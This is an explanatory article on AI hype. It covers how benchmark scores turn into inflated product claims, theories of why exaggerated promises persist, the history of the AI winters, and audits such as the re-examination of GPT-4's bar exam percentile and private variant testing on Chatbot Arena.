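# AI hype and the gap between advertised and actual performance

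## What AI hype is and the feedback loop it is said to drive

AI hype consists of claims about what artificial intelligence can do, or will soon do, that go beyond the evidence available at the time. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) traces it to the start of the field in 1955, when John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" partly to win attention and funding for a summer workshop. A few years later, the New York Times reported that the US Navy had the embryo of a computer that it expected to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. Funding has since dried up more than once, in slumps that researchers call AI winters. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter from a group led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, attributes these slumps to the hype that preceded them.

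Many critics also argue that hype produces more hype. In their account, an inflated claim gets press coverage, the coverage raises expectations, those expectations bring in money and customers, and the money rewards whoever makes the next inflated claim. Parts of this account may be false, and testing it requires a usable definition of hype and a list of the separate steps.

### Error, optimism, fraud and AI washing

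A claim is hype if it goes beyond its evidence, even if the speaker is honest or the claim later comes true.

Hype differs from both error and optimism. A developer who reports a high test score without noticing that the test questions were in the model's training data, a fault researchers call contamination, has made an error. The claim fits the evidence as the developer understood it, but the evidence is bad. An engineer who hopes to have a working product in five years, and gives the reasons it might fail, is optimistic but has not overstated anything. Philosopher Kristen Intemann (2020), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, points out that nearly all scientific claims go beyond existing evidence in some sense, because scientists generalise and predict. The fault in hype must therefore be that the claim is made with more confidence than the evidence supports.

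Fraud requires knowledge and deceit. The US Department of Justice charged the chief executive of the shopping app nate, who had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases except in a few "edge cases". Prosecutors allege that he knew the real automation rate was effectively zero and told employees to keep it secret. In a parallel civil complaint, summarised by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleges that he claimed rates above 90%. If the allegations are true, his claims were hype because they far exceeded the real rate, and they were also fraud because he knew this and hid it. Intemann wants to keep hype and fraud separate because laws and codes of conduct already forbid fabrication, whereas a journalist or a university press office can hype a sound study in good faith.

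AI washing means overstating how much a firm or product uses AI, or what that AI does. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had told clients they used AI in ways they did not. The firms paid a combined $400,000. A service that works well can still involve AI washing if people do the work that the company says its software does.

### A strict definition and some looser ones

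Thais (2024) gives the strictest definition in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, a paper about hype in the research community. Thais counts as hype any performance claim, capability narrative or system description that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means well-designed, reproducible research with results that hold outside the original experiment and that the claimant describes precisely. Saying that a model "understands language" because it did well on a multiple-choice exam doesn't meet this standard, even if the score is right, because it describes the result imprecisely.

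An advantage of this definition is that an auditor can apply it without guessing at motives. But it is too broad. An accurate new result would count as hype until someone repeated it elsewhere, however modestly its discoverers described it. So would an untested assertion that AI *cannot* do something, since that too is a capability narrative without support. The definition also misses true statements that mislead. "Scored 95% on the licensing exam" may be precise and reproducible, but still deceive when it appears in an advertisement for a product that does a different job.

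Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, defines hype more loosely, as the "misrepresentation and over-inflation" of AI capabilities and performance, and the Brooks group describes it as essentially "beyond reality". Both definitions compare a claim with the truth, which often nobody knows yet, and under both, an unsupported claim that turned out to be true would not count as hype. For example, Thais calls self-driving cars perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology and cites Elon Musk, who described self-driving in 2015 as almost a solved problem. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, which counts against a 2022 verdict, also quoted by Thais, that self-driving cars were "going nowhere". Musk still lacked the evidence for his claim when he made it.

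Intemann's own account is better at catching omissions. She defines hype as *inappropriate* exaggeration of benefits, whether explicit or implied, and treats exaggerated risks separately, as alarmism. Her main example of hype is press coverage of a stem cell trial in stroke patients. The trial had eighteen participants and could test only safety, yet the Washington Post's headline was about stunned researchers and a patient who could walk. Six of the eighteen had suffered serious adverse effects. Deciding what is "inappropriate" requires value judgments about what the audience needs from the message and how much evidence is enough given the harm if the claim is wrong, so two fair-minded auditors could classify the same press release differently.

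Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, counts extreme predictions, both utopian and catastrophic, as hype. That definition would include a well-argued forecast because it is dramatic and exclude an undramatic exaggeration in a hiring tool's brochure, although Coyne's checklist for public agencies is largely about claims of the second kind. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reserves the term "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change that stretch into an undefined future, so there is never a date on which anyone could check them. Duarte (2024), in *As the AI Bubble Deflates*, notes that people also use "hype" to mean the amount of coverage or ordinary promotion. The amount of coverage is a poor measure because a genuine breakthrough gets a lot of it too.

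LaCroix and colleagues examine individual words such as "reasoning", "agent" and "hallucination", which have narrow technical meanings for researchers and rich human ones for everyone else. A speaker can benefit from the rich meaning, then claim to have meant the narrow one when challenged. They call this "glosslighting" and hold that it doesn't require intent to deceive. Their analysis makes it plausible that such words mislead readers, but they don't measure how many readers are misled or by how much.

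The definition at the start is the most practical of these for testing the loop, because an investigator can compare a claim with the evidence that existed on the day it was made, without knowing what the claimant believed or waiting for the outcome. The smallest unit of hype is the overclaim, a single statement of capability that is stronger than its supporting test justifies.

### How a test score becomes an advertisement

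Most overclaims about AI products start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Going from a benchmark score to the claims on a sales page takes three leaps in reasoning.

The leap *from test to ability* is the inference from a score to a claim about skill. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a score of 75%. It is a fairly short step from that score to the claim that the system can also do linear algebra from a textbook, since olympiad problems often involve similar techniques, but a very long one to the claim that it has human-level mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the ability the test is named after. The paper stresses that a test too weak to support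 the grand claim may still support a smaller one. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, scores 82%, this does not mean it has 82% of the intended ability, because nobody has established that the grading rule captures that ability.

The step *from ability to product* is a leap because a product adds a search component, instructions, an interface and often a human reviewer to the model, and any of these additions can fail. Sellers of legal research software advertised "hallucination-free" citations on the grounds that their tools drew on authoritative databases. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, reports that when Magesh and colleagues tested the finished tools, those of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

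The last leap is *from product to the buyer's own setting*, which has its own documents, staff and habits. External validation checks this leap by testing a system on data and at sites that its developer did not use or choose. For example, Thais cites an outside audit in which a widely used hospital sepsis alarm from the software company Epic missed most of the cases.

An invented example shows how accuracy can fall between a company's own test and a customer's use. A company gives its model multiple-choice questions about employment contracts, with the relevant clause printed above each question, and the model gets 95% right. Testers then hide the answer options, which is closer to what a lawyer means by understanding a contract, and the model gets 80% right. The finished product must first find the clause in a long scanned document. It finds the right clause nine times in ten and always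 answers wrongly when it doesn't, so its accuracy falls to 0.9 × 80% = 72%. A hospital then buys the product. Half the hospital's contracts are standard forms, and the product is still 72% accurate on those. The other half are old agreements with handwritten amendments, on which it is only 50% accurate. Its overall accuracy for the hospital is 0.5 × 72% + 0.5 × 50% = 61%.

All these numbers are true, but "95% accurate" on the sales page is still an overclaim. The expectation gap is the difference between the performance people expected or saw advertised and the performance they measure in use, which here is 34 points (95 minus 61).

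The multiplication works only because the example specifies how the parts fit together. Reynolds gives a case where it would mislead. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the text, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in a product's drafts. But if the product's search misses a controlling precedent on 20% of requests and nobody checks for omissions, a fifth of the final memos are defective despite those figures. Scores also do not necessarily fall at each leap, because a good search tool or a careful reviewer can make a product better than the model alone.

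The share of a detection system's flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of a population that has the trait in question. If 1% of a hospital's 10,000 contracts contain an unlawful clause, software that flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce 95 correct flags and 495 false ones. Only about one flag in six is right. On a test set with equal numbers of lawful and unlawful contracts, 95% of the flags would be right.

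AUROC is the chance that a system scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With an AUROC of 0.8, the software would give the unlawful contract the higher score in 80 of 100 random pairs of one unlawful and one lawful contract. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it can stay the same between the test set and a hospital while the share of flags that are false rises sharply.

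### The loop, link by link

Thais describes a feedback loop in which laboratories, funders, regulators, the media and the public influence one another, and puts much of the responsibility on researchers. LaCroix and colleagues trace how terms pass from papers to press releases to headlines to investors' presentations, and how the headlines then shape corporate messaging and research agendas, "closing a self-reinforcing loop". Both argue from examples, and neither measures how strong any link is. The table splits the loop into six links that could be checked separately.

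| Link | What happens if the loop is real | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Developers or sellers state more than their tests support | In a fair sample of claims, many go further than the tests behind them | Most claims match their tests or fall short of them |
| Publicity | The press and social media spread the claim and drop its limits | Coverage omits caveats that the original contains, and bolder wording earns more coverage | Coverage keeps the caveats, and sober results get as much of it |
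| Belief | People who meet the publicity expect too much | People who read an inflated version, by random assignment, expect more than people who read an accurate one | Both groups expect the same, or expectations sit at or below measured performance |
| Money and purchases | Investors and buyers pay because of the claim | Firms that make the claim gain more than firms with equally good products that do not | Money follows sales and measured performance, and the claim adds nothing |
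| Deployment | Buyers put the product to use without an adequate test, and it falls short | Performance in use is below the advertised level | Performance matches the advertisement, or buyers test first and turn weak products away |
| Correction or new claim | The shortfall costs the seller little, and another inflated claim follows | Sellers keep their funding after a failure and claim as much as before | Sellers lose money or customers, and later claims shrink |

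The loop either closes or breaks at its last link. Publicity broke it for nate. According to Holland & Knight, the company could not raise more money after a news report in June 2022 cast doubt on its AI. It dissolved in January 2023. Thais gives Musk as an example of the opposite, since he kept promoting self-driving after repeatedly having to qualify earlier statements. In the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle", expectations peak, collapse and then recover to a plateau. This allows for a correction each time, and theorists disagree about why promises inflate again afterwards.

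A feedback loop can also exist but be weak. Hype grows if each round of exaggeration brings enough reward to produce a larger one, and only then is the loop self-reinforcing. If the reward is too small, hype fades unless something outside the loop, such as real technical progress, renews it.

Evidence for every link is not automatically evidence for the loop. Reynolds argues, in the case of benchmarks, that two findings form a chain only if the people, conditions and outcomes at the end of one are the same as those at the start of the next. The same applies to hype. An experiment might show that headlines raise students' expectations, and a market study might show that optimistic investors pay more for AI firms, but these findings connect only if the headlines also raise investors' expectations.

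### Cause, size and frequency

Experiments are the best way to establish cause. When people are randomly assigned to read an inflated headline, a difference in belief too large to be chance must come from the headline. But people who spend ten minutes with an invented advertisement risk nothing by believing it, so these experiments don't show how much hype affects real purchases. Market data involve real money, but they make cause harder to establish, because a firm that talks more about AI may also have better AI or be in a fashionable industry. Field trials that randomly assign a tool can establish both cause and the size of the effect, but only for one tool in one kind of workplace or school.

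The nate case illustrates how an investor might come to pay for automation that does not exist, but it doesn't show how many other companies are like nate. Regulators choose which cases to bring, so legal cases are not a fair sample for estimating how common the problem is.

In a survey that the Brooks group reports, 79% of those who answered disagreed that the current perception of AI capabilities matches reality. Only 36% of the survey's respondents chose to answer the questions on this theme, and the group warns of the resulting bias. The group takes the answers to mean that perception is overblown, but the question did not ask whether perception was too high or too low. A researcher who thought the public underrated AI would also have disagreed.

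## Theories of why inflated promises persist

Hype can persist because failed promises do not always hurt the people who made them. Sociologists and economists have several explanations of why it does. Sociologists mostly study what a promise obliges other people to do, while economists study what a speaker can gain from listeners who cannot check the promise.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

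The best-known sociological account comes from Harro van Lente, a Dutch researcher who asked in the early 1990s how engineers choose what to develop when nobody knows what will succeed. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that promises turn into requirements. The cycle has four steps:

1. Advocates promise that a technology will solve a problem many people care about.
2. Funders, users and regulators take an interest and turn the broad promise into specific demands, such as a price, a performance level or a date.
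3. Developers now have to meet those demands, and rivals have to respond too, because they will lose out if the promise is right and they have ignored it.
4. Everyone compares interim results with the demands. The advocates strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise, and the cycle starts again.

In the third step, even doubters come under pressure to join. Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip studied the rise of membrane technology, the fine filtration of liquids and gases. Engineers at conferences kept asking what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far the Californian companies had got. Each new entrant seemed to prove that the field was real, which put pressure on the next firm. One interviewee told van Lente that membranes must matter because someone from a university was now describing their history.

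An inflated promise can persist even if nobody believes it. Suppose an executive thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that membranes will transform her industry. A small research team would cost €1 million, and being shut out would cost €10 million. Her expected loss from staying out is €2 million, so she funds the team, and her competitors wrongly conclude that she believes the promise.

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe an approach that studies how forecasts affect people in the present and leaves aside whether the forecasts are right. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) used the name "sociology of expectations" for their editorial on the field. The sociologist Kornelia Konrad adds a reason why people can take so long to recognize bad results. In case studies of electronic commerce and interactive television, Konrad found that people interpreted project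 results in light of the expectations the projects were supposed to test. People can therefore blame a failed pilot on bad execution and still think the idea is good.

The theory predicts that firms will invest in technologies their own staff privately doubt, and that they will follow rivals' moves more closely than test results. But most of the evidence comes from case studies of technologies that attracted a lot of attention. Researchers rarely study promises that nobody took up, so the evidence cannot show how often a promise becomes binding.

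### Does hype follow a curve?

Gartner's hype cycle, which the firm has published since 1995, plots expectations for a technology against time. A trigger, such as a breakthrough or a product launch, raises expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations". They then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" before rising gradually to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in ordinary use.

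Technologies often don't follow Gartner's hype cycle, in which expectations rise to a peak, fall into a trough and then partly recover. Michael Mullany, an investor, reviewed Gartner's charts for 2000 to 2016 and found that many technologies appeared just once and that only a handful moved along the curve. In 2024 the Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Van Lente and two colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in 2013 and concluded that hype patterns vary a lot. Graphene, an ultra-thin form of carbon, also fit the curve poorly. Konrad and Alvial Palavicino (2016), in *Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations*, describe its hype as a wave moving across different settings rather than a single rise and fall.

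These tests are rough, partly because the curve is hard to pin down. Its vertical axis has no units and its length is not fixed, so a defender can always claim that a failed technology is still in a long trough. Sales figures are little help, since most of the curve comes before widespread adoption. Belief in the curve can also affect the outcome, because an investor who expects a trough may sell early and help cause one. Still, the recovery is the weakest part of the theory. Someone who reassures buyers that a disappointing AI product is merely "in the trough" is relying on a pattern that most disappointing technologies do not seem to follow.

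### What the economic models predict

The simplest economic explanation is that when buyers cannot check quality, the seller of a bad product can call it "95% accurate" as easily as the seller of a good one. Sensible buyers therefore discount what they hear. If they routinely subtract 20 points from every figure, they will treat a product truthfully advertised at 75% as if it scored 55%, so even honest sellers have a reason to exaggerate. There is some sign of this discounting in practice. Advisers to technology start-ups tell them to avoid phrases such as "game changer" and "best in class" because experienced industry analysts take them as a warning. On this account, hype should be worst where quality is hardest to check, and independent tests or money-back guarantees should reduce it.

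Jeremy Stein's 1988 model, in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, is about managers and shareholders. Shareholders cannot see a firm's long-term prospects, so they treat low current earnings as a bad sign. A good firm that spends heavily on its future may look weak for a while, and a raider could buy it for less than it is worth. To avoid this, managers give up worthwhile long-term investments to raise today's earnings. Stein was not writing about AI or about hype, but the same pressure could lead a manager to announce an AI product before it works. The distinctive prediction is about timing: overclaims should cluster where managers have most to lose from a low share price, for example before a takeover fight or a sale of shares. (Share-price data can test this, and a later section covers them.)

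In a second model, from 1989, Stein showed that this can continue even if shareholders see through it. They expect every firm to inflate its earnings and discount them all accordingly, so a firm that stopped would look worse than it is. Hype could likewise persist among buyers and investors who are not fooled, so money in the loop can follow inflated claims that nobody believes.

Rational herding can occur without pushy sellers or worried managers. Abhijit Banerjee published one version of the theory in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another the same year. Suppose half the products in a market work, and each buyer runs a small private trial that gives the right answer two times in three. Buyers can see who has already bought, but not how other buyers' trials went. A buyer whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by her own trial.

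The first two buyers try the product, get good results and buy it. The third gets a bad result, but she can infer from the earlier purchases that the first two trials went well. Two good results and one bad one leave odds of two to one that the product works, so she buys it too. The fourth buyer learns nothing from her purchase, because she would have bought whatever her own result was. He is therefore in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. If the product is worthless, each trial has a one in three chance of misleading, so there is a one in nine chance that the first two both mislead and that a thousand customers may then be relying on those two small trials.

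The theories differ most in what they predict will happen when a credible public audit shows that a popular product fails. If buyers are herding, sales should collapse suddenly, even among people who never tried the product, because the crowd had so little evidence to begin with. If the problem is that sellers can exaggerate without penalty, the audited product's seller will have to tone down its advertising, but sellers of unaudited products will carry on as before. In Stein's theory, managers would go on exaggerating whatever still raises the share price. Van Lente's account predicts the slowest response, since firms that have hired teams and promised results to their own funders have reasons to explain the audit away. Each theory could be true of a different part of the same industry.

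### Critics, ambiguous words and promises without a date

Critics can spread hype as well. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a vendor's claims but responds with fear instead of hope. One of his targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that presents social media companies as able to steer people's behaviour with great precision, which is also what an advertising salesman would like clients to believe. Vinsel worried that such warnings promote the product and draw attention away from its more mundane, actual harms.

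The charge of criti-hype does not apply to critics who say a product is dangerous because it fails. In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, Bender and Hanna describe how Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The charge is also mistaken when a system has already shown the ability that worries the critic, because the warning then has evidence behind it. The term is useful when the critic's only source for the ability is the company's marketing.

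Ambiguous vocabulary could explain why some claims survive being challenged. LaCroix and colleagues, whose idea of "glosslighting" appears in the previous section, give the example of "chain-of-thought", the practice of having a language model write out intermediate steps before its answer. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", the paper that popularised the method, leaves open whether the model is actually reasoning, despite its title. Readers can remember the title, while the researchers can point to the caveat if the claim is challenged. If this theory is right, correcting a claim will do little good as long as the ambiguous term stays in use.

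Technical words do not always mislead, and people can also be wrong to deny that machines have an ability. Wilson (2025) points out in *NLP Meets the World* that researchers have talked of machines that "learn" since a 1959 paper on programs that play checkers. Wilson also discusses a 2025 paper arguing that language models cannot think because their accuracy collapses on very complex tasks. Human brains have limits on complexity too, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot think.

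Andreu Belsunces's "deep hype" is a theory of how promises avoid correction altogether. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* looks at statements by companies and investors about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a person can. It lists what these statements leave open, including what AGI is, what it will be for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. Each gap lets different investors imagine the version they prefer. Vagueness also helps a technology survive disappointment, because its promoters can change the name or the goal, which is harder to do when a narrowly defined technology fails. Such promises suit venture investors, who look for a few enormous returns and accept that profits may be far off.

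Unlike Gartner's curve and the herding model, Belsunces's argument predicts hype with no trough. But a true promise about the distant future would look much the same as hype. Belsunces doubts that AGI is feasible, and if he is wrong, some of the promises he calls hype may just have been early. His argument is also weaker against forecasts that name a year and a test, because anyone can check them when the time comes.

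### When high expectations are reasonable

High expectations can be correct, although most of these theories treat them as a problem. A project with a one-in-ten chance of returning fifty times its cost is a good investment because it returns five times its cost on average, even though it will probably fail. Nine failures in a row would not show that its backers expected too much, provided that someone had told them the odds. Telling them that the project *will* work would be an overclaim.

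Expectations can also solve a coordination problem. Nobody wants to build hydrogen filling stations before there are hydrogen cars, or the cars before the stations. Bakker and Budde, in *Technological hype and disappointment*, found that hype got firms out of this kind of waiting game and started a real race to innovate, although disappointment followed. Pollock and Williams, in *Hype not noise*, go further and argue that hype may now be part of the digital economy's infrastructure. Hype may also benefit users. The University of St Andrews' *Don’t believe the GenAI hype* (2026) summarises a study of 200,000 posts on X from the five months after ChatGPT's launch, which treats the excitement as a mass learning event. People were sharing their experiences in public, but posts alone can't show that what they learned was accurate.

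The expectations may not have to be *inflated*. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that people often start valuable projects only because they underestimate the difficulties, and then find ways round them. That may be true of some projects, but the ones that were rescued are easier to remember than the ones that failed. Gardner, Samuel and Williams, in *Sociology of low expectations*, studied a clinical team that offered deep brain stimulation to children with movement disorders, and found that modest and uncertain hopes could also give a project momentum. Grand promises can even hold investment back. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of nanotechnology in electronics and drug delivery, found that open-ended promises were powerful in policy debates but left firms reluctant to invest, because nobody had said what customers would want. Hydrogen hype may have worked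 better because a hydrogen car is a fairly definite thing to build.

### Did hype cause the AI winters?

AI's several booms and slumps offer a test of these theories. Historians have found other causes for nearly every part of the usual account, in which researchers promised too much and funders punished them. Rodney Brooks's group also gives that account.

The 1958 New York Times story about the Navy's conscious computer was based on a very small demonstration. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed the perceptron, an early neural network, and the Navy showed reporters a simulation of it on an IBM computer. After about fifty tries, the simulation learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple perceptrons cannot learn certain easy distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two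 switches is on. According to the popular account, the book ended the hype and the funding.

Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of those involved, questioned this "official history" in 1996. The rival approach, which programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules, was already winning researchers and funding before the book came out. Its promoters had hardly been modest. Bender and Hanna accuse Minsky and others of using huge claims with little evidence to win Cold War money, and Minsky's laboratory went on receiving Pentagon funds. If funders were punishing hype, they punished it very selectively. Competition between two sets of promises explains this better. (Neural networks later recovered, with many more layers, and became the basis of modern AI.)

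Hype more plausibly caused the British cuts of the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had yet "produced the major impact that was then promised". Support for AI at most British universities shrank afterwards. Lighthill was holding researchers to their own promises, as van Lente's fourth step would predict. But in a 2020 study of the report, the historian Jon Agar traces its criticisms to Lighthill's lifelong view that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also shows that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the start. Lighthill might therefore have reached much the same verdict even if AI researchers had promised less.

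In the United States, the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military purpose. It applied to every science, including those whose researchers had made no extravagant promises. The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s, and points out that membership of the field's main professional group grew during the decade.

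The 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, began with a clear example of one country's promise committing others. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers in October 1981. By the end of 1983 the United States and Britain had both launched large programmes of their own, mainly because they feared falling behind. The boom was over by the end of the decade.

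Wilson summarises three reasons that the computer scientist James Hendler gives for the slump. American funding cuts from the 1970s took five to ten years to have an effect, because projects already approved kept their funding until they ended. AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to problems where they had made less progress. The hardware for running AI programs also became much cheaper, which disrupted the established order in research. Only the first reason has much to do with broken promises, and even there the evidence is weak, since Hendler explains the American cuts by quoting Lighthill's report on Britain. Hendler also leaves out complaints from customers, many of whom found large sets of rules expensive to maintain.

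The slump looks worse than it was because fewer people called rule-based programs AI, even though companies went on using them for jobs such as checking orders and approving loans.

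## Audits of benchmark claims

Economic theories of hype predict exaggeration wherever buyers cannot check quality. Benchmarks are supposed to let them check, because anyone can see which of two systems scored higher. Audits of benchmarks concern the first link of the loop, where developers claim more than their tests support. In the best-documented cases, the score was accurate but developers overstated what it showed.

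### How a true score supports a false claim

Suppose a company's software correctly answers 60% of the new tax questions that practising accountants send it from their work. The company can still advertise a much higher accuracy without making up any results.

The gap between advertised and actual performance can start with a test that has only a weak link to the job. For example, software could score 70% on a multiple-choice tax exam that states all the relevant facts, but do worse with real clients, who don't. Exams written for people often have similar limits. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score doesn't show that a model can cope with large numbers, which are harder for language models.

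Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, adds a few more points. A model that has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and gets 70% of the others right scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably raised scores on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, because models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. The usual defence is to keep the test questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest in visual reasoning puzzles, gives top scores only for unpublished puzzles.

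Suppose a company trains ten equally good versions of its software. Their benchmark scores range from 70% to 82% by chance, and the company publishes the 82%. It then gives the software a calculator and lets it keep notes between questions, which raises the score to 88%. Testing this way is reasonable if customers get the same tools, but the company compares the 88% with a rival's score from a test without them.

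The last step is the comparison with people. The software outscores 90% of candidates at the exam's resit session, but would have outscored only 60% at the main one. The resit figure makes "outperforms 90% of candidates" true, but accountants using the software still get wrong answers to 40% of their questions.

A comparison group can also make AI look worse than it is. At least two people solved each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, but between two and ten people tried each one. The claim that "humans can solve 100%" therefore describes a group's combined results, and a typical member would probably score lower.

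### What 445 benchmark papers left out

Bean and colleagues studied how often researchers justify treating a test score as evidence of an ability. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine specialists then checked these by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

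One specialist answered a set of questions about each paper: what it tried to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored the answers and what it concluded. To check consistency, the team had a random sample of 46 papers reviewed twice. Agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, all the questions came from easily available data, and in another 27.0%, some did. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

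The lowest figure was the 16.0% of papers that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If two models score 82% and 80% on a 200-question test, luck could easily explain the gap, since the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. Such small leads are common at the top of leaderboards. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores had bunched together.

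Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability they want to measure, stop unrelated skills (such as following a fussy answer format) from affecting the score, choose questions that represent the whole task, and explain the weaknesses of any data they reuse. They should also check for contamination and hold some questions back, compare models statistically, study the models' errors, and argue explicitly that the test is valid. By these standards GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but it is a mistake to cite it as a test of logical reasoning.

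A paper can break several of these rules and still contain a good benchmark, so the review does not show how many conclusions were wrong. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may matter more for advertising.

Kearns (2025), one of the reviewers, has tried to measure construct validity directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* begins with a method from psychology. If people who do well on one verbal test also do well on others, psychologists infer a common verbal ability. Applied to language models, this method mostly picks up model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Similarly, in a group of schoolchildren of mixed ages, the older ones would do better at reading, arithmetic and long jump, and a careless analyst might attribute this to a single talent instead of age.

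Computer scientists' "scaling laws" predict benchmark scores from a model's size but ignore the error in each score. Kearns combines them with the psychologists' approach, using size to help predict a small number of abilities and those abilities to predict test scores, with some allowance for error. On results from a public leaderboard, the combined model fitted the data better for its complexity than the psychologists' model, and predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than the computer scientists' model. This is good evidence that benchmark scores contain information about broader abilities. However, researchers cannot name those abilities from the statistics alone, and a test labelled "reasoning" might belong with the tests of reading.

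### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers take to qualify, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Its score of 298 out of 400 is a comfortable pass in every state that uses the exam. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, examined who the other test takers were.

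The 90th percentile appeared to come from results for the February sitting in Illinois. Most candidates take the exam in July, and many of those in February are there because they failed in July. Martínez recalculated the percentile for other groups:

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays alone |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90 | |
| July candidates in Illinois | about 68 | about 48 |
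| First-time candidates (estimate) | about 62 | about 42 |
| Candidates who passed (estimate) | about 48 | about 15 |

The model and its score are the same in every row. The last row is the closest to what a client might want to know, since only people who pass can practise law. In that row, GPT-4 ranks near the middle overall and well below most new lawyers at writing. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned the essay marks, because the study that produced them did not follow the exam board's official grading procedure. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about how scores are distributed.

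The audit weakened the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam much more than the claim that it passed. A program passing the exam was new in 2023, and GPT-4's predecessor had failed it. Current models are far stronger, so the table is now only of historical interest.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, its expected chance of winning a vote is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

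Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data covering two million head-to-head model comparisons on Chatbot Arena. They found that some companies tested several versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. They found none from academic laboratories.

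To see what a company might gain, Singh and colleagues entered one of their own models twice, without telling the arena that the entries were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, but the same noise lets a company enter one model twice and publish the better score, which will usually be a lucky one.

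The two sides disagree about how much luck can raise a score. Singh and colleagues' paper gives inconsistent results for their simulation: a gain of roughly 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and roughly 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note supporting LMArena's position, says the simulation simply draws scores from a bell curve, so the result depends on the width the researchers chose.

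A rough calculation supports the arena's position on this point. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would then score about 20 points too high on average, and more votes would reduce that excess.

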